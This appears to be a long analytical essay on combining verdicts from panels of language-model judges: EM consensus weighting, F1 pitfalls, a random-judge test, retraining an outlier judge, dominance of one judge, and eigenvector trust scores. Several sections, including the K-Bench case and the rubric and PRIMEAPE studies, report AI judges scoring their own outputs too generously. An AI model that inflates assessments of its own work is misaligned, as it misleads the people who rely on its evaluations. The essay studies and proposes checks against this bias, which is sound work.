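| Random judge | 55.6 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 41.8 |

GPT-4o-mini agrees best with the consensus overall, at 78% to 89%. Llama2-13B has a lower F1 than the random judge on deontology and utilitarianism, but it could still be better than guessing, because F1 penalises judges that rarely approve of anything. A judge that approved of only a quarter of the acceptable behaviours would have an F1 of 39%, even if 90% of its approvals were correct.

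F1 can also overstate how good a judge is. A judge who decides by tossing a fair coin has a recall of one half and a precision equal to the share of behaviours that the consensus approves of. The random judge's 55.6% on justice therefore implies that the consensus approved of about 63% of the behaviours in that category. A judge who approved of everything would score 77%, slightly more than Claude, GPT-3.5 or Llama2-13B.

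Neutral scores are also a problem, because a score of exactly 0.5 counts as disapproval. When Yuan and colleagues counted these scores as approval instead, Llama2-13B's F1 rose from 38% to 57% on deontology and from 42% to 66% on utilitarianism. GPT-3.5's rose from 56% to 78% on deontology. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from neutral scores.

The consensus handles neutral scores differently from F1. If all four judges give 0.5, multiplying the effects in the earlier table gives odds of about 2.4 to 1, or a 70% probability, that the behaviour is acceptable. But F1 counts each 0.5 as a verdict of unacceptable, so all four judges would disagree with a consensus that came entirely from their own scores. F1 applies the same cut-off to harsh and generous judges, while the EM method adjusts for the difference, so GPT-3.5 can have a higher reliability weight than Claude and a much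 lower F1 on deontology.

### Adding a random judge

Yuan and colleagues had no answer key, so they tested whether their method could filter out the random judge. They added this judge to the panel of four and compared the EM consensus with a plain average of the scores.

When the consensus was an average, the random judge agreed with it best under every theory, with F1 scores between 72% and 81%, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement on deontology fell from 77% to 58%. With the EM method, the four real judges' scores hardly changed, and GPT-4o-mini's score on deontology stayed at 78.6%.

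The average fails because the random judge uses the ends of the scale and the others stay near the middle. Call the average of the four real scores m. If the random judge gives a 1, the average of all five is above 0.5 whenever m is above 0.375. If it gives a 0, m has to be above 0.625. The random score therefore determines the result whenever m is between 0.375 and 0.625, which covers a large share of the dilemmas because the real judges' scores are typically moderate. The EM method gives the random judge almost no influence because it gives 1s equally often for both labels.

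This is a good result, but Yuan and colleagues compared their method only with the plain average, which was easy to beat. In a majority vote, the random judge would have had one vote in five, however extreme its scores were.

A random judge is also the easiest kind of bad judge to detect, since its answers are unrelated to everyone else's. The test doesn't include a judge with a consistent bias, several judges that share a bias, or a careful judge with an unusual moral view.

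### Retraining outliers towards the consensus

Yuan and colleagues then tried to bring the least typical judge, Llama2-13B, closer to the consensus. They focused on deontology and utilitarianism, the two theories on which it agreed with the consensus least.

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Llama2-13B splits "deontology" into three tokens and "utilitarianism" into four. The researchers trained only the embeddings of these tokens and a small extra layer that produced the answer, leaving the rest of the model frozen. During training, the model classified the behaviour in each dilemma as acceptable or unacceptable considering the concept of, say, deontology. The training minimised the sum of two quantities. The first was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's answer and the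 consensus. The second was the average distance of the embeddings from their original values, which was included so that the words would keep most of their meaning. The researchers then put the new embeddings into Llama2-13B and used it to score the dilemmas again.

Its F1 score rose from 38% to 59% on deontology and from 42% to 50% on utilitarianism. Retraining raised both scores by only about 6 points when the panel included Moonshot as a fifth judge.

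Part of the improvement probably came from a general shift towards approval. After retraining on the four-judge panel, Llama2-13B's mean score for acceptable behaviour rose from 0.529 to 0.552, but its mean for unacceptable behaviour rose almost as much, from 0.401 to 0.420. The gap between them, which shows how well the model tells the two apart, hardly changed. However, these means cover all five theories, so they dilute any change in the two that retraining targeted. Counting neutral scores as approval also reduces the gains, to 11 points on deontology and 3 on utilitarianism.

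Yuan and colleagues treat successful retraining as evidence that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, which the model had at first misunderstood. Successful retraining shows that the consensus is predictable from the text of the dilemmas, but it is weak evidence of moral knowledge, because a model can learn any pattern that is regular enough. If the panel had condemned every behaviour that benefited women and approved of every behaviour that benefited men, a model could have learned that too, and its F1 would have risen.

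The retraining failed on a panel of four Llama models. Llama2-7B, which agreed least with the panel's consensus, saw its F1 fall after retraining from 40% to 38% on deontology and from 43% to 39% on utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to weak agreement among the four models and count it in their method's favour, because the method "does not fabricate a consensus where none exists".

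But the EM method did produce a consensus for this panel, and the researchers trained Llama2-7B to match it. The method has no equivalent of the eigenvalue check, which would have revealed the problem before the researchers used the labels. Llama2-7B is also smaller than Llama2-13B, so the failure may have happened because it was harder to teach. Both the panel and the model changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell which caused the failure.

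The Llama panel also shows how much a judge's apparent reliability depends on the other judges. Llama2-13B's judgments were closer to the consensus on this panel than on the mixed one. Before any retraining, its F1 on deontology was 38% on the mixed panel and 57% on the Llama panel. Its fitted means were also further apart on the Llama panel, at 0.551 and 0.382, which gives it a higher reliability weight.

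### Comparison with people

Yuan and colleagues also collected human judgments on 400 of the dilemmas through Prolific, a website that recruits study participants. The participants read short definitions of deontology and utilitarianism and rated each behaviour under both, from 1 (totally immoral) to 6 (totally moral). Ratings of 4 or more counted as acceptable. The table shows how often the consensus matched the human verdicts.

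| Dilemmas included | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Rated totally moral or totally immoral | 67.5% | 77.9% |
| The above, plus those rated moral or immoral | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| All 400, including those rated slightly moral or slightly immoral | 56.3% | 60.8% |

On deontology, the models' consensus matched 225 of people's 400 verdicts, or 56%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Tossing a coin would match about half. Even on cases people considered clear, the consensus disagreed with them about a third of the time on deontology and more than a fifth of the time on utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues call the agreement on clear cases satisfying, which seems too favorable.

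Some disagreement was unavoidable, because if people split six to four on a dilemma, no single verdict can match more than 60% of them. The participants also weren't experts in moral theory and could easily have interpreted deontology differently from one another. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the participants agreed with one another, so we can't tell how close the consensus came to the best possible result. They also don't report how well a plain average, or GPT-4o-mini alone, would have matched the same people. The human comparison therefore doesn't show whether reliability weights improved the verdicts.

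Russo and colleagues found a similar pattern with equal weights. They compared the share of people on the forum who found a behaviour acceptable with the share of model answers that did. A mixed panel of models was off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for the best single models. The panel's answers were close to people's when nearly everyone agreed, but off by about 30 points when people were evenly split. Even the best models then often settled on one answer, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. No choice of weights could have fully restored the human disagreement, because it was already missing from the models' verdicts.

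In a smaller case study, Yuan and colleagues asked ten people from Asia and ten from Europe to judge ten dilemmas under both theories, which gives 20 verdicts per group. The two groups agreed on 14. The language models' consensus matched the Asian group on 14 and the European group on 10. It matched 9 of the 14 verdicts the groups shared. Ten dilemmas are too few to show that the models lean towards Asian views, and the researchers don't suggest that they do. But the groups gave opposite verdicts on whether someone should have to keep an ex-fiancée's cat, and a method with one hidden label per dilemma has to treat one group's verdict as mistaken.

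The restaurant dilemma was among the ten. Both groups found the narrator's behaviour acceptable under both theories, while the consensus found it unacceptable under both. The models' explanation under deontology was that traditional dating norms might make the behaviour inappropriate, but few deontologists would accept custom as a moral rule. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* also found that models and people overlapped least on principles of duty.

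### Dissent or poor performance?

Yuan and colleagues say that they aim for coherence over correctness, which is reasonable where no one can establish what is correct. But the consensus is coherent only in the narrow sense that one set of labels and a few numbers per judge fit the panel's scores. The method never compares verdicts on similar dilemmas, so the consensus could approve of a behaviour in one story and condemn the same behaviour in another.

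They also accept that a model may deviate because it has a plausible dissenting view, but their method can't distinguish this from poor performance. One judge might read every dilemma carefully but put unusual weight on keeping promises, while another might often lose track of who did what. Both judges' scores could average 0.53 for the behaviours that the consensus approves of and 0.40 for the others. They would then get the same reliability weight, and both would be candidates for retraining. Llama2-13B's averages are almost exactly these, so we can't tell from them which kind of judge it is.

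The researchers called Llama2-13B misaligned and retrained it when it disagreed with the consensus, but when the consensus disagreed with both human groups about the restaurant, they said the consensus could offer "valuable alternative perspectives". Either description could be right in a given case, but the scores don't support treating the two cases differently.

Reliability is somewhat easier to judge when the questions are about specific theories. A model whose own moral judgments aren't utilitarian can still work out what utilitarianism implies, so a wrong answer about the implications is closer to an error than to a dissenting moral view. Philosophers could therefore mark a sample of the answers for accuracy. The marks would show how well each model applies the theories, but not which theory to follow.

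The dilemmas on which a judge dissents also offer a clue to reliability. A judge who dissents on a dilemma that almost everyone finds clear has probably misunderstood something, while dissent on a contested one is easier to respect. The scenarios that divided Madur's five models were mostly ones that philosophers also dispute, such as torturing a suspect to find a ticking bomb. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts were least stable in ambiguous cases, so dissent there could be noise. Repeating the question, as Boster did with the manioc plants, would expose some of that noise but not a consistent bias.

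Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, used annotators' explanations to separate mistakes from legitimate disagreement in a language task. Four annotators read 500 pairs of texts and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it for that pair now rejected their own explanation.

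The annotators withdrew 129 of 878 labels in this way. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, and the average pair still had 1.5 labels. So some of the disagreement was error, but much of it remained. This rule lets a lone dissenter keep a label that the majority rejects. When the researchers let the other annotators decide instead, agreement rose to 0.69, but a majority could again overrule a dissenter.

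Yuan and colleagues could try something similar, because they already prompt each model to explain its scores, although the aggregation ignores these explanations. Language models might be less suitable for the second round than people. They tend to change their answers when others disagree, so a model might withdraw a verdict because of the disagreement and not because the verdict was wrong. They can also write a convincing explanation for almost anything. *EVADE* (2025), a follow-up that uses explanations written by language models, cites earlier work in which GPT-3's explanations were fluent but didn't always fit the label they were meant to support.

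One could also weight judges directly by the quality of their reasons. Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, did this with comments on 600 highly disputed posts from the same forum. GPT-5.1 rated each comment's reasoning for qualities such as justification, fairness and lack of bias, and recorded whether the comment implied that the narrator had caused harm, intended harm, shown empathy or apologised. A program then settled each of these four points and reached a verdict using fixed rules, such as that intentional harm always puts the narrator at fault.

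Munir and colleagues use a logic solver for this step, but they add no constraints linking the four points, so the solver in effect takes a separate weighted vote on each. The weights range from 2 to 50, so one excellent comment can outvote 24 of the worst. The method changed the forum's verdict on 62% of the posts, mostly from not at fault to at fault. Three reviewers who judged 50 of the posts without seeing either verdict agreed with the new one 86% of the time. Weighting by quality of argument gives a well-argued minority a chance to prevail that it would not have under agreement-based weights. However, a single language model rates how well the comments are argued, so any moral bias in its ratings also biases the weights.

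Most researchers who study models' moral judgment don't try to separate dissent from error. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers and found that 75% compared models' verdicts with some reference standard. Only 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral limits even if it didn't match the standard. Under that test, several different verdicts from a panel on the same dilemma could be acceptable.

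Yuan and colleagues suggest offering the consensus to people as a reference point, not a definitive answer, but people may give it more weight than that. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the same forum. Some then saw how the forum's users had voted, but not their reasons. Of these, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of those who saw nothing about others' views. When people saw only how certain each side was, they tended to move towards the more certain side. These participants were reacting to other people's opinions, and might give less weight to a panel of language models. But a panel that turns four scores of 0.6 into 99% certainty would still mislead people about how sure the judges were.

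## How one judge can come to decide the verdict

A method that weights judges by their agreement with the consensus can end up measuring one judge against itself. Suppose a program repeatedly combines the votes using the usual weights, log(p/(1 − p)), and then sets each judge's p to the share of questions on which that judge agreed with the result. If one judge's weight exceeds the sum of the others, the consensus on every question is that judge's vote. The judge then agrees with the consensus 100% of the time, so p becomes 1, the weight becomes infinite, and every later round produces the same consensus.

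Any judge, good or bad, can come to decide the verdict. The three judges from the earlier example, A, B and C, have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. On 100 typical questions, they all agree on 51, while A dissents alone on 11, B on 15 and C on 23. The table shows where the program ends up from four starting points.

| Dominant judge at the start | A's agreement with consensus | B's | C's | Consensus is correct |
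|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 89% | 85% | 77% | 90% |
| A | 100% | 74% | 66% | 90% |
| B | 74% | 100% | 62% | 80% |
| C | 66% | 62% | 100% | 70% |

Each row is a fixed point, meaning that another round of the two steps changes nothing. The votes are the same in all four rows, so the starting point alone determines which row the program reaches. If a developer starts by trusting C, perhaps because C is the newest model, the program will report that C is perfect and that A, the best judge, is right only 66% of the time.

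### Smoothing, caps and leaving one judge out

A common precaution is smoothing, which adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each judge's record. A judge who has agreed with the consensus on all 100 questions then has a weight of log(101/1), or about 4.6, instead of infinity. In the last row of the table, A and B have a combined weight of 1.1 after smoothing, so C still decides everything. The maximum weight also rises with the number of questions, reaching 6.9 after 1,000.

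Smoothing works better when the judges mostly agree. Madur's five models were unanimous on 79 of 100 scenarios, so even if Gemini dominated the panel, each of the other four would have a smoothed weight of at least 1.29. Their combined weight of at least 5.2 would let them overrule Gemini when all four disagreed with it. If each matched Gemini on only 70 scenarios, their combined weight would be 3.3, and Gemini would decide every case.

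The full EM procedure is less likely to get stuck because it works with probabilities instead of firm verdicts. Suppose it starts with a tiny error rate for C. A and B both contradict C on 23 questions, and each disagreement makes it slightly more likely that C is wrong. In a version with one accuracy per judge and equally common answers, C's estimated error rate grows by about 15% a round while it is small, so C gradually stops deciding the verdicts. But an error rate of exactly zero stays at zero, as it did for the second anaesthetist in Dawid and Skene's fit.

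Even the random judge that Yuan and colleagues added to their panel could have come to decide the verdict in this way. It scored every behaviour 0 or 1, so if the labels had matched its scores, those scores would have had no spread within either label and the judge's weight would have been unlimited. The researchers started every judge with the same means and spreads, and EM moved away from that solution.

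A better safeguard for the two-step program is to measure each judge against the consensus of the other two. When C is dominant, the program would compare C with the weighted vote of A and B. That vote follows A, so C's agreement would be 66%. A and B would still get 66% and 62%, because each would be compared with a vote that C decides. No judge would then outweigh the other two, so majority voting would return after one round. This safeguard fails if two judges nearly always give the same answers, because each then raises the other's score.

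Another option is to cap the weights directly. In the footbridge example, where Gemini had an invented accuracy of 0.9 and the others 0.6, a loose cap, just below the others' combined weight, would let them overrule Gemini only when all four agreed. If the 0.9 is right, this cap lowers the panel's accuracy from 90% to 89%. If Gemini's true accuracy is 0.4, it raises the panel's accuracy from 40% to 47%, still well below the 61% of a simple majority.

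### Who had the most influence on the moral-dilemma panel?

The fitted means and spreads of Yuan and colleagues' four judges also show which judge had the most influence. The first column of the table below is the gap between a judge's mean scores for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, divided by the judge's typical spread. Each score multiplies the odds that the behaviour is acceptable by some factor, and the other two columns give the logarithm of that factor. The logarithms add up across judges, so the panel approves if the total is above zero.

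| Judge | Separation | Effect of a score of 0.3 | Effect of a score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.8 | −3.41 | +2.06 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | −1.35 | +3.08 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.5 | −1.75 | +2.79 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.9 | −0.93 | +1.71 |

GPT-4o-mini had the most influence but did not control the panel. A score of 0.7 from GPT-4o-mini outweighs a 0.3 from any one of the other judges, but not 0.3s from any two. The same is true if the scores are swapped. Moving a score from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the total by 5.5 for GPT-4o-mini, 4.5 for Claude, 4.4 for GPT-3.5 and 2.6 for Llama2-13B. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini had 32% of the influence, compared with 25% if all four had been equal.

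Extreme scores are an exception. A 0 from GPT-4o-mini counts for −8.5, which outweighs 0.7s from all three other judges, which together count for 7.6. Under the fitted curves, GPT-4o-mini scores fewer than one in a hundred behaviours low enough to do this.

The verdicts also moved towards GPT-4o-mini. Yuan and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with a plain average of the four scores and with the EM consensus. GPT-4o-mini agreed more with the EM consensus than with the average on all five moral theories, with gains ranging from 1 point on utilitarianism to 13 on virtue. Llama2-13B agreed less with the EM consensus on all five. We would expect reliability weights to produce this shift whether or not GPT-4o-mini was the better moral judge.

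GPT-3.5 separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour as well as GPT-4o-mini does, but it matches the consensus much less often, partly because its scores for acceptable behaviour cluster near the cut-off of 0.5. According to the fitted curves, GPT-3.5 scores 62% of acceptable behaviours and 8% of unacceptable ones above 0.5, compared with 89% and 28% for GPT-4o-mini. With cut-offs of 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.54 for GPT-4o-mini, each would approve about 82% of acceptable behaviours and 20% of unacceptable ones.

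Counting neutral scores as approval cuts GPT-4o-mini's lead in F1 on deontology from 22 points to 1. It also puts GPT-3.5 ahead on virtue, by 85% to 73%. Someone who picks the panel's best judge by F1 could therefore be picking the judge whose scale best fits the cut-off.

GPT-4o-mini also influenced the verdicts in a way that isn't reflected in the weights, because it wrote the summaries that all the judges read. If a summary left out that someone had warned the narrator beforehand, every judge would miss it, and their agreement would make the verdict look more certain. Removing GPT-4o-mini from the panel would not fix this. Having the judges score a sample of the original posts would show how often the summaries changed their verdicts.

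### Equal weights, unequal influence

A plain average gives every judge the same weight, but a judge who uses more of the scale moves the average further. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models answered 80 two-part questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, then scored one another's answers and their own from 1 to 10. The table shows the lowest and highest average score each judge gave any of the five models.

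| Judge | Lowest | Highest | Range | Model in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.87 | 8.02 | 0.15 | Qwen and Gemini (tied) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 | 9.06 | 0.67 | Claude |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 | 8.67 | 2.58 | GPT |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 | 9.88 | 2.72 | Gemini |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 | 8.68 | 2.69 | Gemini |

The Qwen judge hardly affects the ranking because it adds only 0.03 points more to the average of the model it rates highest than to that of the model it rates lowest. For the Gemini judge, the difference is 0.54 points. A judge has more influence on the average when its scores separate the models more widely, which is also why the random judge had so much power in Yuan and colleagues' test.

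The usual correction is to standardise the scores by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by that judge's spread. On these figures, Gemini stays first but Claude overtakes GPT for second, largely because the Qwen and Llama judges both score Claude above GPT and now count as much as the others. However, the differences between the Qwen judge's scores are no larger than their margins of error, about 0.16 points either way. Standardising magnifies these differences 17 times as much as the Gemini judge's, so it may mostly be adding noise.

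A narrow range of scores can mean that a judge is cautious with numbers or that it can't tell good answers from bad ones, and standardising treats both alike. EM would give the second kind of judge little weight, because its scores would not track the consensus. But then the weights depend on agreement again, which brings back the same problems.

### K-Bench: two judges to one, and the one prevails

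In August 2026, the company K-Dense tested nine AI models on 178 requests that users had sent to its service for scientific work. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *K-Bench*. The requests had no reference answers, so three language models scored every result from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.5, were also among the nine models tested. GPT-5.6-Sol came first and Claude Opus 5 second.

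| Judge | Score for GPT-5.6-Sol | Score for Claude Opus 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.90 | 6.40 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8.20 | 8.29 | −0.09 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8.01 | 8.15 | −0.14 |
| Average | 8.04 | 7.61 | +0.42 |

Two of the three judges put Claude first, but by so little that GPT-5.6-Sol's large preference for itself decided the result. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.20 to 0.64, is well above zero, but it accounts for chance in the choice of requests and not of judges. Testing the models on more requests would therefore only make the same result look more certain.

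Lowering GPT-5.6-Sol's weight would hardly have helped. If the other two judges shared the remaining weight equally, GPT-5.6-Sol would stay in first place as long as it had more than about 7% of the total. A method based on agreement would lower its weight somewhat, because the other two judges agree more with each other than with it, but not to anywhere near 7%.

Standardising the three judges' scores also leaves GPT-5.6-Sol in first place. As a judge, its scores for the nine models have the narrowest spread of the three, so it influences the top of the ranking through the gap it puts between these two models, not by using more of the scale.

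Not letting a model judge itself, the most obvious remedy, makes the problem worse here by widening GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Claude from 0.42 to 0.49. GPT-5.6-Sol is the strictest judge and scores even its own work slightly lower than the other judges do, so removing only those scores raises its average while it continues to mark Claude down. Removing it as a judge altogether puts Claude ahead by 0.12, and using the median of the three judges' scores for each model puts Claude ahead by 0.14.

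Brueckner and colleagues suggest that a future edition should exclude the tested models from the panel or add enough neutral judges to outnumber them. Excluding the tested models from the present panel would leave only Qwen3.8-Max, so one model would again decide the ranking. Its scores would put Claude first by 0.09 points, a lead too small to show which model is better.

To check whether GPT-5.6-Sol was favouring itself, Brueckner and colleagues compare how far each judge scores itself above the other models with how far the other judges score it above them. GPT-5.6-Sol scored itself 2.84 points above the average of the other models, while the other judges scored it 2.01 above, an excess of 0.83. For Grok, the excess was only 0.11. GPT-5.6-Sol also ranked a related model, GPT-5.6-Luna, second of the nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth.

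The judges weren't told which model had done the work, though they may have recognised a familiar style. GPT-5.6-Sol may also have been applying a defensible standard that its own work happens to meet. The panel flagged overclaiming in 33% of its assessments of Claude's work, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 10% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A judge that penalises overclaiming heavily would produce a similar pattern, as would a biased judge that finds more of it in other models' work. No human scored any of the results, so we can't tell these explanations apart.

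### How common is self-preference?

An answer key makes it possible to separate self-preference from a legitimate difference of standards. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether answers met specific criteria. A computer could check some of these criteria, such as whether a program passes a given test. Using only the criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers measured how often a judge wrongly passed it. They then divided each judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

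On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. Among answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it was zero in the easiest group. Its high ratio is therefore probably not explained only by GPT-5 being good at programming and making mistakes that are hard to spot.

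GPT-5 was also the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts on these problems correct. Its ratio is so high partly because it rarely passes other models' faulty programs. Weighting judges by their accuracy against an answer key would have given the most weight to the judge with the strongest self-preference, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show whose programs a judge got wrong.

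A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced the problem without removing it. The panel wrongly passed GPT-5's programs about 4 times as often as unrelated models' programs, down from 20 times when GPT-5 judged alone. For Claude Sonnet, the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3.

Self-preference is harder to measure without an answer key. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective criteria, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. By this standard, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 too high, after correction for its general leniency, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. The two Llama models were less lenient towards their own answers than towards others'.

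This reference can hide the bias of its own members. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five, had a ratio of 1.00, which suggests no self-preference. When the researchers left it or its family out of the reference, the ratio rose to 1.26 or 1.30, depending on which they removed. Leaving a judge out is therefore useful for auditing a panel as well as for setting its weights.

Comparisons with people's preferences show a similar pattern. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and tested twelve judges on them. In nine of the twelve combinations of a judge with itself or another model from its family, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points relative to human annotators and unrelated judges. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness, the most subjective of the five criteria,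 and smallest for safety. But Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10 points while disfavouring those of the related GPT-4 by 7.

When a panel judges what someone did about a restaurant bill, no judge has an answer of its own to favour. Self-preference becomes a risk when the judges evaluate one another's moral reasoning, or when one of them wrote the text they all read, as GPT-4o-mini did for Yuan and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini prefers its own answers, but that doesn't show that its summaries made it kinder or harsher towards the narrators.

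### Rotating the judges and reporting the split

Running a whole panel of judges on every question is expensive. Zhu and colleagues propose taking the judges in turn, with one model judging the first answer, another the second, and so on. Each judge scores the same number of answers, so strict and lenient judges balance out in the average. With five scores per question on MT-Bench, this method disagreed with the full panel about the winner in 20% of trials. The figure was 51% when a single judge gave all the scores and 27% when all five judges scored the same answer. Rotation did better than having all five score the same answer because it sampled five different answers from each model being tested for the same cost.

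Rotation aims to match the full panel's average with fewer judgments, so at best it reproduces that average, including its faults. On K-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol would judge a third of the results and still tend to rank itself first. Rotation also suits rankings better than individual verdicts. If each moral dilemma went to one of Madur's five models in turn, the answer to the footbridge case would depend on which model was assigned to it.

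Letting one judge dominate can be reasonable. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people's preferences slightly better than a majority vote of the top five judges and clearly better than a vote of all twelve. But the researchers needed 11,000 human annotations to find out which judge was best. Without comparable evidence, a panel that follows one judge relies on an assumption about that judge's reliability, and users of the verdict should know this.

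A simple check is to remove each judge in turn and see whether the result changes. On K-Bench, GPT-5.6-Sol stays in first place by about 0.7 points when either Qwen or Grok is removed, and the winner changes only when GPT-5.6-Sol is removed as a judge. The check identifies the deciding judge but doesn't show that this judge is wrong, since the deciding vote on a panel of slaveholders and abolitionists might be the one worth keeping.

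The rule for combining verdicts also affects which judge decides the outcome. The three K-Bench judges recorded whether each result would fully satisfy the user. By majority vote, Claude succeeded on 75% of the requests and GPT-5.6-Sol on 71%. When success required all three judges to accept the result, the figures were 23% and 56%, because that rule gave the strictest judge a veto. Across all nine models, there were 335 cases in which exactly one judge rejected the result, and that judge was GPT-5.6-Sol in 311 of them.

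Brueckner and colleagues print each judge's scores alongside the average and call the top of their ranking unresolved. A panel judging a moral question could likewise report that four models voted against pushing the stranger and Gemini voted for it, and give each side's reasons. Anyone who has to act on a single verdict should choose the rule for combining the votes before seeing them, since on K-Bench anyone who chose the rule afterwards could have picked the winner.

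## Models that rate one another: eigenmorality and EigenBench

Judges can also rate each other, and a panel can then give more weight to judges who are rated highly. This sounds circular, since we need to know which judges to trust before we can tell whose ratings should count. In *Eigenmorality* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained how to solve this with the method Google used to rank web pages, where a page is important if other important pages link to it. Everyone starts with the same score and passes it on to those they trust. The process repeats until the scores stop changing.

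Suppose each of three judges has one unit of trust to divide between the other two.

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Judge B | 1 | – | 0 |
| Judge C | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |

If a, b and c are the stable scores, each must equal the trust that the judge receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it:

a = b + 0.2c

b = 0.5a + 0.8c

c = 0.5a.

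Only the proportions matter, so we can set a to 1. The third equation then gives c = 0.5 and the first gives b = 0.9. These values also satisfy the second equation. Dividing by their total of 2.4 gives scores of 0.42 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.21 for C. Mathematicians call a list of scores that a table reproduces in this way an eigenvector.

A plain average of the three rows would rank B first, with 0.43 against 0.40 for A. The stable scores rank A first because B, which scores well, gives A its full trust, while most of B's support comes from C, which doesn't score well.

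### Ninety-eight against two

Aaronson first applied the idea to conduct. People earn moral credit by cooperating with others, and they earn more if those others have a lot of credit. His former student Tyler Singer-Clark tested this on programs playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or take advantage of each other. He and Aaronson defined two versions of the score. "Eigenjesus" rates cooperation from 0 to 1, so a player never loses credit for cooperating. "Eigenmoses" rates it from −1 to 1, so a player also earns credit for punishing wrongdoers.

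Aaronson gives a counterexample to both versions of eigenmorality. In it, 98% of people are always kind to each other and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature such as a long nose. The 2% are kind to each other and cruel to the majority in return. Both versions rate the 98% as almost perfectly good and the 2% as almost perfectly evil.

Among 100 people who each start with one credit and count as kind to themselves, eigenjesus gives each majority member 98 credits after one round and each minority member 2. After the second round they have 9,604 and 4, and the minority's share keeps shrinking towards zero. Eigenmoses gives each majority member 98 − 2 = 96 after the first round and each minority member 2 − 98 = −96, and later rounds keep the same proportions. Reversing every sign would also satisfy the eigenvector equation, but it would make the 2% the good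 ones. Starting everyone with equal positive credit selects the majority's version, as starting from the vote shares did in the Dawid–Skene model.

The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that eigenmorality scores can't distinguish a crime syndicate hated for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority hated for being different. Aaronson suggested recording who started the hostility and whether they had good reason to think the other side immoral. This could work in a game where the order of moves is known, but there is no first move to record when a panel of judges rate one another's moral views.

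Giving everyone a fixed amount of trust to divide, as in the example with three judges, makes the result less extreme but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of the 100 people trusts members of their own group, themselves included, ten times as much as outsiders. The stable scores then have the ratio 98 × 10 + 2 = 982 to 2 × 10 + 98 = 118, so a member of the majority scores about eight times as high as a member of the minority, only because the majority is larger.

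Aaronson notes that trust scores can also give a minority more weight than it would have in an ordinary vote, if the most respected members of the majority trust it.

### Plato's objection

Aaronson found a similar idea in Rebecca Goldstein's book *Plato at the Googleplex*, in which Plato visits present-day America. A Google programmer named Marcus tells him that the company's ranking method can settle what justice is. Millions of people would give their moral judgments and rate one another's, and the most reliable judgments would be those that the most reliable people rated highly. Plato gets Marcus to see that the method has several versions and that picking one already involves moral choices, so no such method can be the ultimate ground of morality.

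In Singer-Clark's tournament, the program that always cooperated came first under eigenjesus and below the median under eigenmoses. Choosing a scale therefore means taking a moral position, before collecting any data, on whether it is good to be kind to someone who mistreats others.

Aaronson accepts the objection but replies that it also applies to Google, whose engineers need some prior idea of importance to design and evaluate a ranking that is still extremely useful. The comparison is only partly convincing, because someone searching for a train timetable can see whether the first result contains it, but a person who consults a moral ranking has no similar way to check whether it worked.

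Aaronson sees a bigger problem with using trust scores to make political decisions. Web links contain information because people have reasons for linking besides raising a page's rank. If a network of trust ratings existed only to settle disputes, people could decide which outcome they wanted and then claim to trust whoever would help bring it about.

### How EigenBench works

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025) applied Aaronson's idea to language models. It ranks models by how well their behaviour fits a written list of values, called a constitution. The constitution for kindness has eight criteria, such as preferring the response that seems to come from real caring rather than a show of concern.

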